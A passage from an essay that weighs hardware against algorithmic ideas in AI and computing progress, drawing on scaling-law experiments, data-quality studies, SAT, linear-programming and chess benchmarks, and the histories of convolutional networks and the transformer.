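All of these comparisons took place at around 10^15 FLOP, and the missing factor could be hiding at larger scales. So Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. With C as training compute in FLOP, they found:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

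The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute rises. We can find its gain at a given compute budget by calculating its loss there and solving the LSTM's formula for the compute that would give the same loss.

| | At 10^16 FLOP | At 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's loss | 4.70 | 2.68 |
| Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | 1.5 x 10^17 FLOP | 3.2 x 10^25 FLOP |
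| Gain | About 15 | About 3,200 |

The gain grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain from later refinements depends much less on scale, because a transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093.

*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), an essay on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's blog, suggests that bottlenecks explain why one design would have a steeper curve. One is the LSTM's fixed-size memory, and another is that its training signal fades as it travels back through a long passage. Attention removes both problems. A bottleneck like this barely affects a small model, but its effect compounds as the model grows. If that is right, the experiment may understate the transformer's advantage, because the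 training passages were only 128 tokens long.

### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more training text, and it involves no new architecture. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any budget increase into model size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who named their demonstration model Chinchilla, found that this left models far too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

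Gundlach and colleagues use a budget of 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP as the frontier for 2023. At that budget, by their formulas, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule can match the 2020 rule's loss with 3.7 times less compute. This reduction in compute is only about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, but about 7 times at 10^23.

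Their total for 2012 to 2023 is then 3,360-fold, the product of 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 for the rebalancing and 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of this total, and the two scale-dependent changes (the transformer and the rebalancing) account for 88 percent. The total is less settled than the scale-dependent share. The abstract still gives a total of 6,930-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues put the share at "close to 90%" in the ICML conference version.

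Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the results at frontier budgets depend on a straight line continuing for at least five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slope matters by changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way. If the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Little has also been published on how to tune large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve.

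Other evidence suggests that scale-dependent changes matter more than the 88 percent implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the fixed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs is probably too low. Two later studies estimated gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the gain at the frontier, though the size of that gain seems far too uncertain to quote to three figures.

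### Who gets the credit

Scale dependence makes it hard to divide progress between hardware and ideas even when every number is known. Suppose a laboratory goes from training LSTMs at 10^16 FLOP to training transformers at 10^22. Measured by what an LSTM would need:

- The extra compute alone, still spent on LSTMs, is worth a factor of a million.
- The switch to transformers alone, at the old budget, is worth about 15.
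- Both together are worth about 3.2 billion.

A million times 15 is only 15 million. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from having both the idea and the hardware, so it can't correctly be assigned to either one. People who credit it to the transformer will conclude that one invention drove the field, while those who credit it to the chips will conclude that the invention was modest and that spending accounted for the rest of the progress.

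Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to estimate how much algorithmic progress there would have been if compute budgets had stayed constant. It compares a 21,400-fold gain along the historical path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP, most of which comes from the transformer. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of algorithmic progress might be worth only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to ten years of Moore's law. Whether ideas or chips advanced faster therefore depends on the size of the model being trained.

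### Data as a third factor

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the training data, because they judged models by loss, and losses on different texts aren't comparable. The September 2026 experiment scored its models on benchmark questions instead, so it could vary the training text too.

The experimenters picked one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published how they built it. The earliest data set is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. The experimenters trained combinations of recipe and data set at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They tuned the learning rate, looked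 for the best split between parameters and tokens each time, and scored the results on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. The experimenters also ran all 49 combinations at about 3 x 10^18 FLOP, and found that adding a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Good data seems to help old designs about as much as new ones. (Each combination ran only once, so some of the other 12 percent is noise.)

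Effects that add up in test scores do not necessarily multiply when expressed as compute. The separately measured gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but replacing both the recipe and the data gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. One possible reason is that the smallest models score close to chance on multiple-choice questions whatever text they learn from, so their scores differ little. Multiplying the separate gains would overstate progress, as it did in Gundlach's experiments.

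Which data is better also depends on the test. Training on the Pile, which mixes scientific papers, program code, legal opinions and patents with web text, gave much worse results on OLMES than training on the older OpenWebText. But OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English prose, and a test of programming would probably have ranked the two data sets differently.

The result fits an argument that researchers were already making. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), also by Millidge, argues that few of the purely algorithmic changes of recent years had a massive effect, and that better data has mattered far more than most of them. Epoch AI supports this by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.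 Much of the gain could come from the training text. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and a small model can learn from a large one's outputs with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

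Data doesn't fit well on either side of the old argument about hardware and understanding. Finding a better way to filter text takes ingenuity, but mostly of a trial-and-error kind. Researchers train small models on several versions of the text and keep the version that works. This doesn't require a theory of deduction, and it doesn't come automatically with faster chips. The supply of data is also limited, since most of the data sets in the experiment are different selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl.

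### What the two experiments imply for the claim

If "concepts" means the design of models, evidence from the years after the transformer supports the claim that hardware advances faster. Recipes improved 1.24-fold a year at 10^19 FLOP, which is slower than the roughly 1.5-fold a year for single chips and far slower than the growth of training budgets. Better data also gave a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Combined progress of 1.57-fold is well below the threefold that Ho's regression found for pretraining, and one likely reason is that some gains depend on scale.

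The longer record from 2012 seems to fit better with the view that AI progress depends on breakthroughs, because one change of architecture accounts for most of the measured gain. We can't tell from an experiment on efficiency whether the transformer could have come much earlier.

But in these experiments an LSTM could reach the same losses as a transformer if it were given more compute. If Gundlach's curves hold at today's scale, which is a big assumption, an LSTM trained with the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra would match a transformer trained with about 10^23 FLOP. The transformer would then have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8,000, equivalent to some six years of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Without it, those losses would have been reached later, but still reached. In practice the delay would have been longer than six years, because LSTMs make poor use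 of parallel chips, and FLOP counts leave out that inefficiency.

### Why small experiments can mislead about large models

The experimenters who compared recipes and data still think model research matters, mainly because it has made larger training runs possible. As models grow, numbers overflow, training signals vanish or explode, and memory runs out. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* gives the example of QK-norm, a rescaling step inside attention. It does little for the loss of a small model, but without it the attention scores in a large one can grow until training becomes unstable. A test at 10^19 FLOP would therefore show a gain of about 1 from QK-norm, even though the gain has no sensible upper limit for a developer whose large run would fail without it.

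With data, the error may be in the opposite direction, because strict filtering suits small models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice when compute was low, but it became the best for models of 330 million parameters or more, given enough repeated passes through the text. Large models even learned something from documents with their words in random order.

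At present budgets, frontier developers should probably loosen their filters rather than stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens might overtake training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the largest known training run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits the best share of text to keep as growing with compute, C, at a rate of C^0.14 for one collection and C^0.25 for another. Both fits put that share near 3 percent at 10^19 FLOP, and at 10^23 they give 10 and 30 percent respectively. So part of the 12-fold gain from data may come from filters that happen to suit models of the size tested.

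Poor tuning can also mislead, but it is easier to fix. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that giving every data set the same training settings can rank them wrongly, because developers retune the settings for a full-scale run. Training the small models at a lower learning rate brought their rankings of 23 data recipes much closer to those of large, tuned models.

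For architectures, even experiments far larger than these can miss a difference. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports 64 training runs with up to 8 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, carefully tuned designs scored almost alike, even though each run used about 8 x 10^20 FLOP, some 80 times the largest budget in the data experiment. At one to two trillion tokens, an addition that takes little compute and mixes each token's numbers with those of nearby tokens consistently helped transformers. At 8 billion parameters, it reduced the training text needed by about 30 percent. The largest runs cost around $100,000 each, so few university groups could have found this out by direct comparison.

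Some abilities don't appear even then. Allen-Zhu gave models a few people's birth years, told them that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asked for Bob's year of birth without letting them write out any steps. No model reliably beat guessing. An experiment cannot rank designs by a skill that none of the trained models has, and models trained with 10^19 FLOP probably lack much of what people mean by general intelligence.

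An advantage measured at small scale may shrink or grow at larger scale, so small-scale results can't be reliably corrected in one direction. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 rules for adjusting the weights and found that the best alternatives' advantage over AdamW shrinks with model size, to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a rule whose advantage grows with scale, to about 1.4-fold. Extrapolation works better when the training recipe stays fixed. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute. They also cite many failures when the data or other parts of the recipe changed, and stress that only larger runs can show whether a small-scale result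 carries over.

### Reinforcement learning

Neither of the two main experiments covers reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of the last two years. Little can be learned about it from a small pretraining run, because the method can only reinforce successes that already occur. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will get at least one success on about 0.2 percent of the problems and learn almost nothing from the others. If it succeeds one time in five, it will get at least one success on 97 percent. An algorithm that works very well with a large model could therefore look useless with a small one. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be strongly scale-dependent for reasons like this, but concedes that nobody has measured it as cleanly as pretraining loss.

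The best public evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted each recipe's results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is that share before reinforcement learning starts, and A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Many popular adjustments changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but left the ceiling about the same. Others changed the ceiling, and some recipes that led when compute was limited fell behind as it increased. For stable recipes, the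 early part of a run predicted the rest well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a numerical fix raised the ceiling on a training recipe's success rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generated answers and the ones that adjusted the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities, and using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer brought them into line. A larger model also raised the ceiling, so more hardware was another way past it. People who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect barriers of this sort, which no amount of compute can get a given recipe past, but this one was raised without a breakthrough.

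## Old and new programs on old and new computers

The original claim was about deduction and decision-making, so training experiments on language models test it only indirectly. Programs that deduce or make decisions on exactly stated problems have existed for more than sixty years. Some check logical formulas, some find the cheapest plan that meets a list of requirements, and some choose chess moves. Researchers can still run many of the old programs on new computers, and can run new programs on old computers.

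In most of these comparisons, software gained at least as much as hardware. But hardly any of the gain came from a new theory of reasoning, and many other kinds of algorithm have barely improved.

### How the two-by-two design works

The design has two programs, an old one and a new one, and two computers. Let t(program, computer) be the time a program takes on a given problem. Then:

hardware gain = t(old program, old computer) / t(old program, new computer)

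software gain = t(old program, old computer) / t(new program, old computer)

Dividing the software gain by the hardware gain leaves t(old program, new computer) / t(new program, old computer), so comparing these two times is enough to show which gain was larger. Running the new program on the new computer shows whether the gains multiply. If the total speedup exceeds the product of the two gains, some of the progress came from having both, as with transformers and large training budgets.

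The problems have to be small enough to fit in the old computer's memory and easy enough for the old program to solve, which excludes many of the problems people now care about.

### Logic

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)" is satisfiable because it is true when B and C are true. A SAT solver can also check deductions, because a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. There are 2^n ways to set n variables. For 300 variables that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a solver can try only a tiny fraction of them.

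The standard method from the early 1960s sets one variable, works out which other values this forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s researchers added clause learning. After a contradiction, the solver traces which choices caused it and adds a rule to the formula that forbids that combination, so it never tries it again elsewhere in the search.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) ran three old and three new solvers on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. It used 200 problems from earlier solver competitions and allowed 15 minutes for each. The table gives the number of problems solved.

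| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved slightly more problems on average than old solvers on the new one (94 against 80). Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved.

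Much of the progress needed both the new computer and the new solvers. The old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. The number of problems solved is a crude scale, so the exact split doesn't mean much. Still, MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the weakest of the new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because its developers tuned it for modern machines. The old solver Grasp, by contrast, gained almost nothing from twenty years of better hardware.

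The old group already included clause learning, so the comparison mostly measures later refinements. Solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth allow a more direct test of clause learning itself, because he wrote them all in the same style. His plain backtracking solver solved 4 problems on the 2019 computer, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 on the 1999 computer, so twenty years of hardware improvements did not make up for the lack of clause learning. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, did make up for it, raising the backtracking solver's score on the 2019 computer to 45.

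Some of the experimenters' choices reduce the measured gains from hardware. They used one processor core, capped memory at 512 megabytes and left out the large problems that only a modern machine can hold. The choice of problems may also favour the new solvers, since developers had often tuned their solvers on the same set.

### Where the 43-million-fold figure comes from

A linear program is a problem such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make, where the profit and the limits on labour and materials are all expressed as weighted sums of the amounts made. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, which allows for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse, but makes the problem much harder to solve.

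In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its example, from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production planning problem solved by linear programming. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. People have quoted the figures ever since as if they described algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that linear programming is a single example and may not be typical.

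The number appears to come from one experiment by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) describes starting the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 in November 2002, to solve a problem with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the software became about 43,500 times faster.

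The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, 29.8 days multiplied by a round 1,000 for the difference between computers. A 1988 computer would almost certainly have lacked the memory for the problem. The software gain was measured, but on only one problem. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that, over a whole set of test problems, CPLEX's linear programming improved 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004, while machines improved 1,600-fold. Software still improved more, but by a factor of about 2 rather than 43.

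All three versions in the famous run used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The 43,500-fold gain came from better ways of carrying out this forty-year-old algorithm, which specialists had recently thought was close to its limit.

### A backlog of ideas in integer programming

Solvers usually start on a mixed-integer program by ignoring the whole-number requirement. If the resulting plan opens 0.4 of a warehouse, the solver splits the problem in two, with the warehouse closed in one branch and open in the other. It repeats this until no remaining branch can beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Cutting planes are extra constraints that reduce splitting by ruling out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number plan.

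Ralph Gomory published a cutting-plane method in 1957, and mathematicians developed the theory through the 1970s and 1980s. Commercial programs nevertheless used only plain splitting until 1998, four decades after Gomory's paper. When CPLEX's developers added cutting planes, along with supporting features, the new version was almost ten times as fast as the previous one, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Bixby's history attributes some of the delay to older solvers being closed systems that researchers could not easily build on.

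The total software gain is hard to compare with the hardware gain because the result depends heavily on which hardware is meant. Bixby estimates that integer-programming software became more than 1.1 million times faster between 1991 and 2015, and that current software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a current machine by a factor of about 400. That implies a hardware gain of roughly 2,800. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar software gain, 780,000, but a hardware gain of 570,000, which would make the two almost equal. The larger hardware figure matches the growth in speed of the world's fastest supercomputer. Most of that growth came from adding processors, which a solver from 1991 could not have used.

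### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a newer and more careful comparison in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. For every problem, they took the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 and the fastest of several from around 2020, and ran both on the same modern desktop computer. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran unchanged old code on that computer and on an 870 MHz Pentium III.

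The new hardware was about 20 times faster. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Part of the 50-fold speedup is arguably due to hardware, because the new solvers could use eight cores and the old integer solvers only one.

The average leaves out the problems on which the solvers improved most. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically finished these in under two minutes. There is no sound way to convert the failures into a speed-up, because the result depends on the time limit and on how heavily one penalises a failure. Koch and colleagues show that these choices can move the speed-up for the whole collection from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold.

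More computing power would have solved few of the problems that the old solvers failed on. Giving them 24 hours instead of 2 let them solve only 14 more. Sometimes no amount of time is enough. In a small example from Bixby, the task is to find whole numbers x and y, which may be negative, that make x + y as large as possible while 2x + 2y is at most 1. Since x + y must be a whole number no greater than one half, the answer is 0. Plain splitting never reaches this answer, because whenever it restricts x, a fractional y can make up the difference, and the two can grow without limit in opposite directions. A simple check before the search solves the problem at once.

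The missing idea here was small, like the numerical fix that raised the ceiling in Khatri's reinforcement learning experiments, and programmers could add it without replacing the method.

Graphics chips are an example of hardware getting ahead of ideas. None of the leading solvers used them in 2020, because the chips are best at dense arithmetic and the data in these problems are mostly zeros. Researchers have since designed linear-programming methods for the chips, and *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) reports very uneven results. On one problem, the fastest of these methods took 3.2 seconds and the conventional solver Gurobi took 1,862. On another, Gurobi took 413 seconds, the fastest graphics-chip method took almost 13,000, and the other four graphics-chip methods had not finished after five hours, when their time ran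 out.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and software in integer programming since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Koch's combined figure is at the bottom of that range. The survey attributes the gain to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique.

### Chess

In 2020 Hippke, a contributor to online discussions of AI progress, tested how well a modern chess engine would have played on old computers. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, could search, matching each limit to the speed of an older computer. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent of the available points.

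At modern desktop speed the engine rated about 3,400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a good home computer in 1997, it rated about 3,000, and it fell to Garry Kasparov's level of about 2,850 only at the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimates that better programs were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. (The result has since become a stock example in arguments about hardware overhang.)

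Readers raised several objections, some more damaging than others:

- Hippke simulated the old computers. The test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any desktop had in 1994, although extra memory seems to help chess engines only a little.
- Matching computers by instructions per second flatters the old ones. By Hippke's own benchmarks, a Pentium from the 1990s searched about 20 positions per million instructions and a modern chip about 47. That is a factor of a little over 2, small beside the claimed gain.
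- Stockfish's developers test each change by playing new versions against old ones. Without modern computers they might never have found the improvements, even if the finished program would have run on a 486.
- The result says how much better a 1997 program could have been. It doesn't say how much room for improvement is left now, in chess or anywhere else.

The objection about development matters most for the claim, and a two-by-two test can't answer it. Running a finished program on an old computer shows that the hardware was sufficient for the idea, but not that anyone could have found the idea with it.

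In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether newer engines were better in general or had mainly adapted to faster machines. He proposed the reverse experiment, running an old engine on new hardware. Hippke tried it in 2021 and reported the results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on a modern computer, which left no way to measure the gap between them.

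Hippke then compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with one from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at this task. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three, which fits Hippke's estimate that algorithms explain 50 to 70 percent of the progress. The games were all very short. The newer version evaluates positions with a small neural network, so some of the software gain comes from machine learning.

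The balance also depends on speed. In the 2020 data, halving the engine's computing power reduced its strength by about 300 points at the slowest setting and about 30 at the fastest. Hardware mattered much more when computers were slow than it does now.

### How much the rates vary

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records from fields including SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small steps. Algorithms did somewhat better in the comparisons above. Grace's data are noisy and end before the modern boom in neural networks.

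Fields whose progress is well documented may also be the ones that improved more than most. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises Grace's study, cautions that integer programming attracted attention because it had already improved so much, and that other kinds of optimisation show less consistent gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* adds that businesses had long wanted better integer-programming solvers, which sets the field apart from many others.

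Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this selection by starting from textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each containing every known exact method for one problem, such as sorting a list. An algorithm counted as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input. For example, going from n^2 steps to n·log2(n) cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000 when n is a million.

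| Size of the problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Nearly half the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Some already had the best possible algorithm, and others may have received little attention or remained intractable. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because researchers replaced exponential-time algorithms with ones whose running time grows far more slowly as problems get larger. Sherry and Thompson point out that no amount of hardware can substitute for such a change.

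Progress in a single family usually came in rare, large jumps, while hardware improved smoothly. Grace's smoother curves don't necessarily conflict with this, because they track practical performance, where many small changes add up.

Worst-case step counts are an imperfect measure of an algorithm's usefulness. Clause learning greatly expanded what SAT solvers can do in practice, even though their worst case is still exponential. The measure also overstates the value of some well-known matrix multiplication algorithms, which need fewer steps in theory but have such large constant factors that nobody uses them.

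### What exact problems leave out

Converted to yearly rates, the comparisons that allow it look like this:

| Field | Period | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 1.59x | 1.66x |
| Linear programming (Koch and colleagues) | About 2001–2020 | 1.16x | 1.12x |
| Mixed-integer programming (Koch and colleagues) | About 2001–2020 | 1.16x | 1.22x |
| Chess (*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*) | 2013–2021 | 1.30x | 1.54x |

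The hardware column covers ordinary computers, mostly running on a single core. Training compute for AI models grew 4.3-fold a year, much faster than anything in the table. But that much compute would do little for an old integer-programming solver, because most of the problems it fails on are ones it could not solve even with many times the computing power.

So for exact deduction and decision-making, the claim that concepts lag behind hardware is mostly wrong, provided that "concepts" includes better search methods and engineering. If "concepts" means a theory of reasoning, these fields offer no test of the claim, because they had such a theory from the start. Logicians knew what makes a deduction valid long before anyone wrote a SAT solver, and the objective of a linear program defines what makes a decision best. Programmers lacked a quick way to find the answer.

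General intelligence has no such definition. Small improvements to SAT solvers accumulated so reliably in large part because developers can check every answer and discard any change that makes the program slower. Nobody can check a diagnosis or a business strategy that way. Readers of Christiano's post similarly complained that chess is far from typical of what AI researchers work on. Christiano said in the exchange that chess has an unusually long history and unusually clear measures of performance, which is true, but these also make it less typical.

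These programs also need a person to first turn a messy situation into variables and constraints. Bixby describes a customer's problem with just 51 variables on which a solver made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million branches. The cause was the customer's formulation, which let the variables grow without bound, as in the small example above. Choosing the variables and noticing when they are the wrong ones is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and making a solver faster does not give it that ability.

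## How earlier changes of method in AI came about

A person has to choose a solver's variables, but a neural network can learn useful features from raw data. The changes of method that most improved these networks were convolutional networks for images, the transformer for language, and reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning.

Convolutional networks needed fast parallel chips and enough labelled photographs, which took more than twenty years to arrive. The transformer depended on a new idea, which came within a year of its newest main component. Reasoning models needed a base model good enough to learn from its own attempts. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logic programming, met its hardware target but didn't convince people of its approach.

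| Method | Idea | Persuasive result | Missing in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | AlexNet, 2012 | Parallel chips, labelled images, technical fixes |
| Transformer | Attention added to recurrent networks, 2014 | Translation scores, 2017 | The idea of using attention alone |
| Reasoning models | Prompting models to write out their steps, 2022 | o1, 2024 | Stronger base models and a training recipe that worked at scale |
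| Logic programming | Early 1970s | None | A way to acquire knowledge, and a clear advantage over rivals |

### Convolutional networks and AlexNet

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, so a filter that detects edges in one corner detects them everywhere. Developers usually train it by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to adjust its weights. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and deep convolutional networks to 1982. Some of these are dates of reprints, and the best-known paper on backpropagation appeared in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group had used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits.

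Most vision researchers were unconvinced by neural networks until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the annual ImageNet contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each. Krizhevsky's team averaged the predictions of several networks and got 15.3 percent of the photographs wrong, while the runner-up got 26.2 percent wrong. On photographs from the 2010 contest, a single network got 17.0 percent wrong, compared with 25.7 percent for the best earlier method.

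*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with 60 million parameters that took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. At their top speed of about 1.6 trillion operations per second each, the cards could have done roughly 1.5 x 10^18 FLOP in that time. A 1989 workstation doing ten million operations per second would have needed almost 5,000 years to do the same computation, or well over a thousand years if the cards ran at a third of their top speed.

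Faster conventional processors would have helped less than one might expect. Hooker explains that they executed instructions largely one at a time and fetched data over a single channel to memory, which made them poor at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, designed for video games, do many simple operations in parallel, and neural network researchers adopted them.

Chips explain only part of the delay, because researchers were running convolutional networks on graphics cards by 2006 but still lacked enough data. Until ImageNet appeared in 2009, most collections of labelled photographs held tens of thousands of images, far too few for a network of AlexNet's size. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet images.

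They also needed some technical fixes. One was a simpler non-linear function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It made a small test network learn about six times as fast. Another was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network can't just memorise its examples. These fixes were ideas too, but small ones. Krizhevsky's team wrote that the network's size was limited by the memory on the cards and by how long they were willing to train it, and that faster cards and bigger data sets would be enough to improve the results.

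Researchers had the main concept behind convolutional networks by 1989 but had to wait two decades for the hardware and data, so the original claim is backwards in this case.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, are slow to train. Each update of the network's memory needs the one before it, so a passage of n tokens takes n steps however many processors are available. Developers could still train on several passages at once, but with long passages they soon ran out of computer memory.

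Researchers added attention to recurrent networks in 2014 so that a translation program could look back at particular words. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. This allowed parallel training and put any two words one step apart in the network, however far apart they were in the text.

They tested it on standard translation tasks. The scores below are BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations.

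| System | English to German | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 x 10^19 |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 x 10^18 |
| Recurrent system with mixture-of-experts layers | 26.0 | 2.0 x 10^19 |
| Several convolutional systems combined | 26.4 | 7.7 x 10^19 |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 x 10^18 |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 x 10^19 |

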